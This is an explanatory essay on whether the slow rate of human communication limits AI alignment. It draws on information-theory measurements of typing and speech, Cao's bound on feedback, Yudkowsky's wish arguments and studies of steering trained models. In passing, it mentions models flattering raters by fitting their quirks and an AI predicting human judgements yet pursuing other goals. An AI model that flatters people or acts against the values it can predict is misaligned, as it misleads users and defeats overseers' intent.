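# Is communication bandwidth the bottleneck in conveying human intent to AI?

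## What is claimed about bandwidth, and what would make it true?

Bandwidth here means the highest rate at which a person can send information to an AI system. People do this mostly by typing, speaking, clicking, and rating or choosing between answers, all of which are slow compared with data exchange between computers. Some technologists believe this slowness keeps AI systems from doing what people want, and a few have founded or funded brain-implant companies partly for that reason. Other possible causes are that people haven't decided what they want, that they know things they can't put into words, or that an AI system understands a request but does something else. Researchers call the general problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend *alignment*. Whether a faster channel would do much for alignment depends on what the slow channel prevents people from conveying.

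### The argument from slow output

The best-known version of the claim comes from Elon Musk, a co-founder of Neuralink, which implants electrodes in the brain so that people can control computers by thought. He explained it at length in an August 2024 podcast interview (Lex Fridman, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Musk estimated that a person puts out less than one bit per second averaged over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time. An AI, he said, might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, so even a benign one would find waiting for a human to finish a sentence "like talking to a tree", a comparison Fortune (2024) also highlighted in its report of the interview.

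A bored AI is not obviously misaligned, but Musk addressed alignment more directly some twenty minutes later, when Fridman asked whether Neuralink is the best available approach to AI safety. Musk said it may help but declined to call it a panacea. He reasoned that someone who wants to make a plant happy has little to go on, because the plant gives so few signs of what it needs, and that an AI trying to serve slow-talking humans is in much the same position. He thought AI could align better with "collective human will" if human output rose by three to six orders of magnitude. By September 2026 he was making the claim more firmly, telling 央视财经 (2026), the finance channel of China's state broadcaster, that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment of people and machines. He also brought up the trees again, according to 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026).

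In the 2024 version, Musk counts each token as one bit, but a token usually carries more. If each carried five bits, 40,000 tokens a day would come to 200,000 bits, or 2.3 bits per second, which leaves the gap to terabits about as wide as before. A more serious problem is that a daily average measures how much people use the channel and is little guide to how much it could carry. In the 2026 interview, Musk put peak human output at roughly 100 bits per second. If people average only one or two, they leave about 98 per cent of their daily capacity idle. His claim could still be true, because a channel that is idle most of the day can be too slow when people need it. The question is then whether the channel reaches its limit while a person is trying to tell an AI something.

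Alexander Embiricos, who leads product work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, made a related claim in December 2025. (An agent is an AI system that carries out many-step work on a computer by itself.) TechBriefly's *OpenAI Codex head says human typing speed is a bottleneck for AGI* (2025) quotes him calling human typing speed, or the speed at which people can juggle several prompts, the "current underappreciated limiting factor" on the way to artificial general intelligence. He was talking about productivity, and he wanted agents that need less prompting and less checking, so that people would have less to send, rather than faster typing. Unless the agent also checks its own work, he said, "you're still bottlenecked on, like, can you go review all that code?" (quoted in Gülen, *OpenAI exec says your typing speed is the main bottleneck to AGI*, 2025). Reviewing code takes reading and judgment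 but hardly any typing, and the episode page, Lenny's Podcast's *Why humans are AI's biggest bottleneck*, lists typing speed and the growing burden of review as separate topics.

OpenAI gave a reason closer to Musk's in January 2026, when it joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a company developing brain-computer interfaces (devices that turn recorded brain activity into commands, text or speech). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and that Merge's devices are meant to work at much higher bandwidth. It also says that such interfaces will benefit from AI that can interpret intent and cope with "limited and noisy signals", so the AI would do much of the work of recovering what the user means. OpenAI has a stake in the claim, since its chief executive, Sam Altman,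 is also a co-founder of Merge in a personal capacity. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Neuralink's latest figure for cursor control is 11.32 bits per second, whereas Musk in 2024 thought a megabit per second possible within five years.

None of the three states what is probably the strongest form of the claim, but it can be put together from their remarks. AI systems can carry out more and more of what people ask, and each person will direct many of them at once; Musk expects one person to run hundreds or thousands of robots and digital agents. If 100 bits per second are divided among a thousand agents, each gets a tenth of a bit per second, or one yes or no every ten seconds. At that rate, people leave out conditions they care about because spelling them out takes too long, and the agents have to guess. A faster channel would let people state those conditions.

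Musk told Fridman that a speaker compresses a concept into a few syllables and hopes the listener will unpack it into something similar, which loses a lot. But he also raised a good objection to his own argument. The need to compress may force people to work out what is essential, and with a higher data rate they would very likely become more verbose. He compared this with computer memory. His first computer had 8 kilobytes and he thought about every byte, whereas a phone app that only displays a greeting now takes up megabytes. He would still rather have the bigger computer. The comparison seems a little too reassuring, since wasting memory does almost no harm, while padding in a request can obscure the one condition that mattered.

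### Bits, rates and capacity

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A guest who is as likely to want tea as coffee conveys one bit by saying which. Choosing one dish from eight equally likely ones conveys three bits, because three yes/no questions, each halving the list, are enough to identify it. Predictable answers convey less. If the guest takes coffee nine times out of ten, the answer conveys about 0.47 bits on average, since the host could usually have guessed it.

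An *information rate* is the number of bits that a person or device conveys per second, excluding whatever is predictable or lost to noise. A diner who taps one of the eight dishes every two seconds sends 1.5 bits per second. If the diner always taps the same dish, the rate is zero at any tapping speed, because every tap is predictable.

*Channel capacity* is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with errors made as rare as one likes. A switch that registers one yes or no per second, and gets it wrong a tenth of the time, has a capacity of about 0.53 bits per second rather than one, because identifying which presses were wrong would take an average of 0.47 bits per press. Musk and OpenAI use "bandwidth" to mean the capacity of the channel from a person to an AI.

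People who discuss bandwidth often confuse the rate at which a person sends information to the AI with the total information the AI needs and the effort the person spends deciding what to send.

The total depends heavily on the receiver. A waiter who knows that the guest is vegetarian, and that only two of the eight dishes qualify, needs one bit where a stranger needs three. Musk made much the same point about phones, saying that their biggest problem is working out what the user wants, which is why they have autocomplete. He also said that a listener who already knows a meme's template gets a whole structure of ideas from a small addition. In both examples the receiver is better informed but the sending rate is unchanged, which suggests a way to close the gap without an implant.

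Deciding what to send is a separate difficulty from sending it. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* recounts that when OpenAI's Codex team let agents work for thirty minutes at a stretch, it found that users often could not specify complex tasks precisely in advance, so it had agents draft a plan for the user to approve before starting. That difficulty has little to do with typing speed. In the 2026 interview, just after his remarks on bandwidth, Musk gave young people good advice about the content of the message. He told them to get as broad an education as they can, because directing a robot well requires being able to put a question together and, above all, to tell the robot clearly what you want.

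Suppose a request takes 600 bits, the person can send 10 bits per second, and working out what to ask takes five minutes. Sending then takes one minute out of six. A channel a hundred times faster cuts the total from 360 seconds to just over 300, but the AI receives the same 600 bits, so the result arrives sooner and is no closer to what the person wanted. A faster channel can improve the result only if it changes what people send, for instance because they stop leaving things out.

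### Four steps at which a wish can go astray

Fulfilling a person's wish through an AI takes four steps: the person forms the wish, the person expresses it, the AI understands it, and the AI acts on it. The person's *intent* is what they want a particular request to achieve, including any unstated conditions. The *specification* is whatever the AI has to infer that intent from, whether instructions, examples, choices or ratings.

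A woman might ask an agent to arrange a dinner for her father's eightieth birthday. She may not have decided whether she wants thirty guests or five, so her wish is not fully formed. She knows that he can't manage stairs but fails to express this. She asks for "somewhere quiet", meaning no loud music, but the agent misunderstands and starts looking at country inns. Finally, the agent understands her price limit but exceeds it because the only restaurant with an online form is more expensive.

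Bandwidth directly affects the step of expressing intent. With a faster channel, she might well have mentioned the stairs. It could also have helped indirectly with the music, if she had used it to say more about what she meant by quiet, and perhaps even with the guest list, if reacting to a few draft plans had helped her decide. It would not have helped with the price, because she had already stated the limit and the agent had understood it.

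### When the narrow part comes before the channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, models the first half of this sequence mathematically. U is what the person truly wants, H is the judgement they arrive at, and Y is the feedback they give, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. The AI sees Y and the public context of the task, S, but never H. Information about what the person wants therefore reaches the AI through two stages, U → H → Y, each with its own capacity. Cognitive capacity is the most information about U that H can hold, and articulation capacity is the most information about H that Y can carry.

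The quantity of interest is the mutual information I(U;Y), the number of bits by which seeing the feedback reduces uncertainty about the wish. For any given context,

I(U;Y) ≤ min{ I(U;H), I(H;Y) } ≤ min{ cognitive capacity, articulation capacity }.

This follows from a standard result called the data processing inequality. The feedback depends on the wish only through the judgement, so it cannot contain information about the wish that the judgement lacks. It also cannot contain more information about the wish than about the judgement.

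Suppose a person has one of sixteen equally likely wishes, so identifying it takes four bits. The person can tell only which of four equal groups the wish belongs to, which gives two bits. If the interface has two buttons, the AI learns one bit. With four buttons it learns two. With sixteen buttons, or a thousand, it still learns two, because the person has no grounds for choosing among the extra ones. The AI could learn more only if the person's judgement became finer. If the person could tell all sixteen wishes apart, sixteen buttons would convey all four bits.

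The smaller capacity is an upper limit, and Cao notes that a real cascade may stay below it. Suppose a judgement contains one bit about the wish and one bit about the rater's mood that day, and a single yes/no button happens to report the mood. Each stage passes one bit, but nothing about the wish gets through. A second button would help here, even though the stages have equal capacity. Extra capacity is therefore useless only when everything in the judgement that bears on the wish already gets through.

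Cao regards cognitive capacity as the typical bottleneck. Research on how people simplify decisions supports this modelling choice, but the paper measures neither capacity and leaves that to future work. The capacities count bits per item of feedback, not per second. An interface that lets people press the same button more often therefore doesn't change articulation capacity, while one that lets them write a paragraph instead raises it. Two features of the set-up matter more for the argument about bandwidth. First, the model assumes that the person has a definite wish U for the judgement to capture, which may not be true of someone who has yet to form one. Second, the inequality covers only information that comes through the person. Whatever the context already reveals about the wish, as with the waiter and the vegetarian, reaches the AI without using the human channel.

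### A test for the bottleneck

A *bottleneck* is the step that, if improved alone, would most improve the result. We can therefore test any claim about bandwidth by speeding up the channel, while keeping the person, the task, the AI and the AI's prior knowledge the same, and seeing whether the AI's behaviour comes closer to what the person wants. Sending more words per minute or getting the same answer sooner would not count as success. If people use the extra speed to add conditions they had been leaving out, and the results improve, the channel was the bottleneck. Longer messages with the same results would mean that the limit lies somewhere else.

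To show that bandwidth is the main limit, the gain from increasing it must be larger than the gain from improving another step, such as by giving the person more time to think or using a better AI with the same keyboard. Real comparisons seldom isolate bandwidth. Someone who switches from typing to dictation communicates faster, but also revises less and phrases things differently, so a change in the result may be due as much to how they compose the message as to how fast they send it.

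## How fast can a person send information?

Musk's figure of 100 bits per second for peak human output was a rough estimate, and probably too high. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of a century and puts the rate at about 10 bits per second. The paper is mainly about why the brain takes in around a billion bits per second through the senses but acts on almost none of them. Its figures also help us judge how narrow the channel from a person to an AI is.

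### Ten bits per second

Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. A very good one manages 120 words per minute, or two per second, which at five characters a word makes ten keystrokes per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry about 4.8 bits and the typist would send 48 bits per second. But much of English is predictable (after "th", an "e" is a safe bet), and Zheng and Meister put its real content at about one bit per character, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. So the typist sends

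2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random letters. Most people also type much slower than 120 words per minute. According to Zimmer (2024) in The New York Times, 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words per minute, or just over 4 bits per second.

This calculation counts which key the typist strikes but not how hard or for how long. Some such decision is unavoidable, because the information in a movement depends on how finely one measures it: a scratch recorded in microns has far more possible versions than one recorded in centimetres. Zheng and Meister settle the matter by giving the person a task. Their measure is

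I = H(A) − H(A|C),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do next, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Whether a keystroke lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds makes no difference to the manuscript, so it counts as noise. If the typist makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero and all the remaining variation counts as information.

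To test whether slow fingers explain the limit, Zheng and Meister also considered speech. Narration at 160 words per minute, the recommended pace for instructional talks, comes to about 13 bits per second. They also looked for tasks that separate seeing from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and a record holder who looked for 5.5 seconds took in 11.8 bits per second. He then needed about seven seconds to solve it. If hands were the main obstacle, looking should have taken much less time than solving. Meister concluded in an interview that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck (*The Transmitter*, "Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'").

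The full list of activities is more scattered than the headline figure suggests.

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 | copying at 120 words per minute |
| Listening to English | about 13 | narration at 160 words per minute |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | syllables per second × bits per syllable |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7–9 letters per glance of 200–250 milliseconds |
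| Recognising objects | 30–50 | line drawings shown for half a second |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Pressing the key for a lit lamp | about 5 | reaction times with 2–10 lamps |
| Moving the arm between targets | 10–12 | best performance in short bursts |
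| StarCraft, professional player | 10 | button presses |
| Tetris, top-ranked player | about 7 | placements of falling pieces |

Some of these estimates are very rough. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume 36 equally likely placements and three to four pieces per second, which should give 15 to 21 bits per second rather than 7. In their text, they estimate 16.7 bits per second for a StarCraft champion during intense fighting. Neither discrepancy brings the rate close to 100 bits per second, and they say that many of their numbers are probably reliable to within a factor of two.

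Reading and object recognition are among the highest entries, but they measure how fast people take in information. In the object experiment, most viewers could name two of sixteen drawings shown for half a second. Choosing a name from a thousand common nouns takes 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. However, this rate counts only the time the drawings were visible and leaves out the time viewers spent working out what they had seen and naming it. The reading figure is more useful because it suggests that people can read an AI's answer about three or four times as fast as an expert can type a request, and perhaps ten times as fast as an average typist. Only the figure for speech, 39 bits per second, seems to show people sending information much faster than 10 bits per second.

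### Why speech comes out at 39

That figure comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), who studied whether languages that sound fast also convey more information in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading translations of the same 15 short texts aloud at their normal pace. Excluding pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, the speakers averaged 6.63 syllables per second. The researchers then used large collections of written text to estimate how many bits a syllable carries in each language, and their estimates ranged from 4.8 in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to talk faster, so information rates are fairly similar across languages, with a mean of 39 bits per second.

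The bits per syllable depend on how well one can predict the next syllable. Coupé and colleagues predicted it from only the previous syllable, and only if that syllable belonged to the same word. If someone asks for a restaurant with "wheelchair access", this method treats "ac" as the start of a new word that could be almost anything, and predicts "cess" only from "ac". A listener who has just heard "wheelchair" could guess "access" before the speaker began it. Coupé and colleagues note that a wider context would refine their estimates, and Zheng and Meister, who include the figure of 39 bits per second in their list, acknowledge that the true rate is lower.

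Speed explains some of the gap between 39 and 13 bits per second. The readers in the 17-language study averaged 6.63 syllables per second, but they had practised their texts, and the study didn't count their longer pauses. Narration at 160 words per minute is only 4 syllables per second, if an English word averages about one and a half syllables. The rest of the gap is due to prediction. The readers' average syllable carries about 5.9 bits, whereas a typical English syllable carries a little over three at one bit per character. At one bit per character, the readers' pace would come to about 22 bits per second. Twenty-two is probably a fair upper estimate for fluent speech without pauses, and people composing a request as they go will pause.

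Trott's *Do different languages really convey information at the same rate?* raises the more basic objection that the study measures how predictable the syllables are, not how much they tell a listener about the speaker's meaning. The same objection applies to the typist's 10 bits per second. A listener needs some bits to learn whether the speaker chose "somewhere quiet" or "a place without much noise", but those bits convey almost nothing about the restaurant. People must therefore convey information about what they want at a lower rate than they produce text, and neither study estimates the difference.

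### Better prediction, fewer bits

Shannon estimated the information content of English in 1951 by having people read part of a text and guess the next character. Zheng and Meister round his result to one bit per character, although *Information Theory and Language* gives it as 1.3. The same paper describes a much larger experiment, in which Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii collected over 100,000 guesses from 683 people. These guesses implied about 1.4 bits per character overall and about 1.22 in the best trials.

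Language models are better at this game than people. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and if the token that comes next had probability p, it carries log₂(1/p) bits. A token given a probability of 99 per cent carries only about 0.015 bits. The average over a long text is an upper bound on the true information content, and a better model gives a tighter bound. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) that the average keeps falling as the model is given more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, and that in some kinds of text it shows no sign of levelling off. English may therefore not have a fixed number of bits per character.

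Recent measurements show how much the number of bits per character depends on the model used to compress the text. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) used a small model, with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), to compress English Wikipedia text about 7.05-fold. Each character normally takes up 8 bits, so this is 1.13 bits per character. Gemma 4 31B, which has about sixty times as many parameters, scores 6.9 on English Wikipedia and 9.1 on fan fiction on Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)*. Read as percentages of the original size, these scores correspond to 0.55 and 0.73 bits per character. With these figures, Zheng and Meister's rates change as follows.

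| Activity | 1 bit per character | 1.13 bits (small model) | 0.55–0.73 bits (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average typist, 51 words per minute | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.4–3.1 |
| Fast typist, 120 words per minute | 10 | 11.3 | 5.5–7.3 |
| Narration, 160 words per minute | 13.3 | 15.1 | 7.4–9.7 |
| Reading, 28–45 characters per second | 28–45 | 32–51 | 16–33 |

The typing is the same in every column. The rate falls because the receiver can predict more of the text, and for a request to an AI, the receiver is a language model. By this measure, an ordinary typist gives a good model only two or three bits of new information per second. But a better model also needs fewer bits to recover the same sentence, so the sentence takes just as long to send. Adams and colleagues' compressor relies on the same fact, since it can produce a small file only because whoever unpacks it has an identical copy of the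 model. To judge whether a low human rate is a problem, one therefore also needs to know how many bits the message requires, measured with the same model.

### Musk's daily average

Musk's claim that people average less than one bit per second over a day holds up better than his assumption that a token carries one bit. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured about 3.7 bits per token by running a large language model over 925 Reddit stories.

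To average one bit per second, a person would have to send 86,400 bits a day. At five characters a word and one bit per character, that is 17,280 words, or 108 minutes of uninterrupted talking at 160 words per minute. With the larger model's figures, the total is 24,000 to 31,000 words, or roughly two and a half to three and a quarter hours. A teacher might exceed that on a working day, and many people must fall well short of it. So Musk's "less than one" is plausible for many people, and talkative people probably don't average much more than one.

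With a peak of about 10 bits per second instead of 100, people who average one or two still leave 80 to 90 per cent of their capacity unused. The lower peak matters more for someone who might direct a thousand agents, because each agent would get one yes or no every 100 seconds instead of every ten. More keyboards or microphones probably wouldn't help, because conscious thought seems to handle one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister cite experiments in which people with two competing tasks have to delay the second, and chess grandmasters, who consider possible moves one after another even under time pressure. If anything, the measurements strengthen the case for worrying about bandwidth when one person directs very many agents.

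### Walking, balancing and throwing

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Zheng and Meister had considered unconscious processing, but mainly as a way of taking information in. Their example is an experiment that raised kittens among vertical stripes. A kitten whose visual system fully adapted to orientations within a 40-degree range, rather than all 180, would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. They come closer to Sauerbrei's objection with their calculation that a tethered fly corrects its steering at 0.62 bits per second as the scene rotates around it. That is about a hundredth of the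 rate at which a single neuron in the fly's visual system conveys information about the same kind of motion. This is some evidence that automatic control can also be slow, but it covers only one direction of steering, and Zheng and Meister concede that a freely flying fly may do better. Sauerbrei may well be right about human balance, but people don't use their balance to tell an AI system what they want.

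In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, estimates the information in the body's movements at about 465 bits per second. Angle gives each of 14 major groups of joints ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second, so each group takes log₂10, or 3.3, bits per sample. But this assumes that every joint is equally likely to be in any position a tenth of a second later, whatever it and the other joints are doing now. A bent knee usually stays bent for longer than that. The calculation has the same flaw as counting 4.8 bits for every keystroke, and the true figure must be a good deal lower.

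Angle accepts that people make decisions slowly, not at 465 bits per second, but argues that they still want to see, move and feel at full resolution. That is a reasonable thing to want, though the argument also benefits companies that sell high-rate implants. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and into the right hoop on seeing a dog. The throw uses much of the body and takes constant correction, but an onlooker learns only whether the player saw a cat or a dog, which is one bit.

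The rest of the body could still matter to an AI. Zheng and Meister treat the timing of keystrokes as noise because it has no effect on the manuscript. But to an agent waiting for approval of a booking, a long pause before "yes" may signal doubt. People already give off such signals without trying, so the AI would have to observe more closely, but the person wouldn't have to send anything faster.

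### Copying and deciding

Almost every task behind these figures has a right answer supplied by someone else. The typist copies a manuscript, the cuber restores a cube, and Coupé and colleagues' speakers worked from texts they had already read several times. A known answer lets researchers tell signal from noise, but it also means that nobody had to decide what to say. Zheng and Meister say that people reach their capacity only in special conditions, such as professional typing or competitive gaming, and that a typist's capacity assumes legible handwriting, a familiar language and a comfortable chair. Someone writing a request to an AI has no manuscript to copy, so the measurements set an upper limit on how fast a person can send a finished request but don't measure how long it takes to arrive at one.

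Among these examples, the game of Twenty Questions is the closest to a free choice. A player thinks of something within a few seconds, and if well-chosen yes/no questions regularly identify it in twenty steps, the player had about 2²⁰, or a million, things to choose from. Twenty bits in a few seconds is again 10 bits per second or less. But any choice will do in Twenty Questions, so the player doesn't have to work out which is best. Someone planning a birthday dinner can type "thirty guests" in under three seconds but may need all evening to decide between thirty and five.

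## How much information must a request carry?

Whether 10 bits per second is slow depends on how long the message must be, which depends on what the listener already knows, as in the example of the waiter and the vegetarian guest. If the listener has no other clues, a person must send log₂M bits to identify one of M equally likely wishes.

### A trip and a program

Suppose an AI travel agent can book a million different trips and has no idea which one its customer wants. Identifying the trip takes log₂1,000,000, or about 20, bits, which a person can send in 2 seconds at 10 bits per second. People usually ask less compactly. "A week in Lisbon in May, no early flights, under 800 euros" has twelve words and about 60 characters, so it contains about 60 bits at one bit per character. A fast typist still needs only six seconds to type it, and an average one about 14.

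An agent that has booked the customer's last ten holidays may consider only a thousand trips plausible, so 10 bits are enough to specify one. Like a token in a text, a wish to which the listener assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to convey, so the agent's expectations can also make a request longer when the customer wants something unusual. If the customer has gone to the beach ten years running and now wants to cross Iceland on foot, the agent may have given that trip a one-in-a-billion chance. Conveying it then takes 30 bits, ten more than if the agent had known nothing about the customer.

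A large piece of software involves far more choices than a holiday. Suppose it has 10,000 independent yes/no design choices, with both answers equally likely. The full specification is then 10,000 bits, which takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to send at 10 bits per second. But if the person needs five seconds to make each choice, deciding takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. A channel a thousand times faster would cut the sending time to one second, but the total time by only about 2 per cent. Five seconds is an assumption, and is probably too long for choosing the colour of a button and too short for choosing how to store customers' data. Still, sending would take longer than deciding only if the average choice took less than a tenth of a second.

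Real design choices depend on one another, and some options are more likely than others. "Make it look like our other app" might settle hundreds of choices at once. If the agent can guess each choice correctly nine times out of ten, each carries 0.47 bits, and the whole specification shrinks to 4,700 bits, which take under eight minutes to send. The person disagrees with only about 1,000 of the agent's guesses, but has to find them among all 10,000. Even at one second per guess, that takes nearly three hours.

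### What happens when too few bits arrive

Cao, whose two-stage model of human feedback put a ceiling on how much an AI can learn about a wish, also works out how often the AI must then get it wrong. Roughly, the average loss is at least the cost of a mistake multiplied by the share of the necessary information that fails to arrive. With logarithms to base 2,

R ≥ (ε + Δ) × max{ 0, 1 − (C + 1) / log₂M }.

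R is the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, and M is the number of possible wishes. C is the most information about the wish, in bits, that can get through both the person's judgement and the interface. The right action has a loss of at most ε, and any wrong action has a loss of at least ε + Δ. The extra 1 is a one-bit allowance from Fano's inequality, the standard result behind the bound.

Take the million trips again, and suppose the AI receives 10 bits. If the right trip costs nothing and any other trip is a complete failure, then ε = 0, Δ = 1 and

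R ≥ 1 − (10 + 1) / 19.93 ≈ 0.45.

The AI will book the wrong trip at least 45 per cent of the time, however capable it is. It does much worse if the 10 bits always narrow the million trips to about a thousand equally likely ones, because it then picks the right one only once in a thousand tries. The error rate can get close to 45 per cent only if some requests carry far more information than others. For example, a customer who names the exact trip half the time and says nothing useful the other half also conveys 10 bits on average, and the AI fails about half the time.

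The formula also gives the capacity needed for a target error rate. With a million trips, an error rate below 5 per cent requires at least 18 bits, which take less than two seconds to send. With a trillion trips, it requires at least 37. Cao concludes that AI systems meant to serve many people's values at once need a proportionally better channel from humans. That follows from the formula, but the number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of the number of wishes, so squaring the number of wishes only doubles the bits.

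The bound assumes that the M wishes are equally likely and that the context gives no hint which one is real, so it doesn't apply to the agent that remembers ten earlier holidays. It also assumes that no action satisfies two wishes, which matters more or less depending on how bad a near miss is. Suppose someone wants ten restaurants ranked, and the loss is the share of pairs that the AI puts in the wrong order. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings, but two of them may differ in only one pair out of 45. If the AI receives 10 bits, the bound then guarantees a loss of only about 1 per cent. The bound guarantees a large loss only when being slightly wrong is nearly as bad as being completely wrong.

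Cao stresses that the bound doesn't depend on how much training data the AI has, so collecting more ratings can't push the error below it. An AI that trains hard on such feedback may instead start to fit the raters' quirks, which Cao suggests may explain why models flatter people. But in the model each new rating concerns a new wish. The limit depends on the total information people give about a single wish, and they can usually give more. If the customer answers a second round of questions about the same trip, and the answers provide another 10 bits, the guaranteed error falls to zero.

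### How much of human morality must be spelled out?

The customer who requests a trip in two seconds also wants to come home alive, and doesn't want the agent to rob anyone to pay for the flight, but the 20 bits include neither wish. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mindless device that would need to be told all of this. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. His device, the Outcome Pump, keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building tells it to increase the mother's distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws the mother's body into the sky. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

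Each patch closes one route and leaves countless others open. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, though it would have to be long. A slow channel would delay such a message, but he also points out that people don't have one ready to send. Nobody's brain stores the statement that blowing up a burning building with one's mother inside is a bad idea. People judge the plan when they picture it, and they never think to picture most of the plans they would hate. Even with a much faster connection to the Outcome Pump, the user would have forgotten to mention the gas main.

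In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving a single part of human values out of the message can destroy nearly all the value of the result. He imagined a mind with almost every human value but no dislike of repetition, which spends eternity replaying one perfect experience. He claimed that several omissions, though not necessarily all, would be this disastrous. If he is right, the future of civilisation resembles the million trips, where any mistake ruins everything. If near misses are usually tolerable, it's more like the ranking of restaurants. The essay relies on thought experiments and on arguments spread over many earlier posts, which don't show how common the disastrous omissions are.

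By 2023, some AI models had much of the missing knowledge. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He also observed that it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and that anyone could read its answers. Barnett argued that people could use such a model as a "human value function", so specifying human values had turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers had expected. He added that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cared about those values. One commenter restated his point in terms of information, saying that a line of code that asks GPT what is good is a very short message that points to roughly human values.

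Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict human judgements. He argued that the complexity of human values makes it harder to get an AI to pursue them, and that an AI can predict a judgement without acting on it. In the same comments on Barnett's post, someone noted that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the AI's own reasoning. Another objection was that better knowledge of the world shortens the description of every goal, including bad ones, so what matters is whether the good goal is easier to specify than other goals. Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about human preferences, but doubted that this would hold under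 much stronger optimisation.

The two sides disagree less about bandwidth than they seem to. If an AI can already predict ordinary human judgements, people don't have to send them. If it predicts them but pursues something else, sending them again faster is unlikely to help. People still have to send whatever is specific to the person and the occasion, such as the father who can't manage stairs, but that takes a far shorter message than describing a whole morality.

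Some writers also dispute that an AI needs a whole morality to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the most important motivations are those that make an AI reject opportunities to go rogue. These motivations concern the AI's actions rather than the long-term future, and they needn't resemble human ones as long as they hold up in the situations the AI meets. This seems plausible, and it would greatly reduce what people must convey to make an AI safe. It would do little to help the AI carry out ordinary requests well, since a safe AI could still book a restaurant with stairs for someone who can't climb them.

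### How little it takes to steer a trained model

If a language model already contains most of what a task requires, a short message should be enough to bring it out. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) estimates how short. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, where the program can use a trained model whose size isn't counted. The experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and following instructions. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the figures are upper limits. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, achieved strong results on some tasks, and a few kilobytes were often enough to adapt a model.

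At 10 bits per second, 151 kilobytes would take about 33 hours to send and 3 kilobytes about 40 minutes. Models that had only learned to predict text could reach the best scores, but typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Further training in answering questions and carrying out tasks shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude. So a model may contain the necessary knowledge long before a short request is enough to elicit it.

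Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller figure in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They left all 7.6 billion parameters of a Qwen2.5 model fixed and trained an add-on with 13 adjustable numbers. These occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which a person could send in 21 seconds. The model's score on school-level word problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's score on the same test as 88 per cent, so the real gain may be smaller. But across six mathematics tests, a 13-number add-on trained on harder problems raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the improvement from retraining the entire model.

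The training method mattered as much as the size of the add-on. When the model learned by imitating worked solutions, 13 numbers brought it to only 83 per cent on the word problems. Morris and colleagues think this is because worked solutions are full of incidental detail that the model can't distinguish from what matters. In the more successful method, the model tries a problem and is told only whether its answer was right. This feedback carries at most one bit per attempt, but all of it is relevant. Long requests pose a similar difficulty, since some of what people write in them is also incidental.

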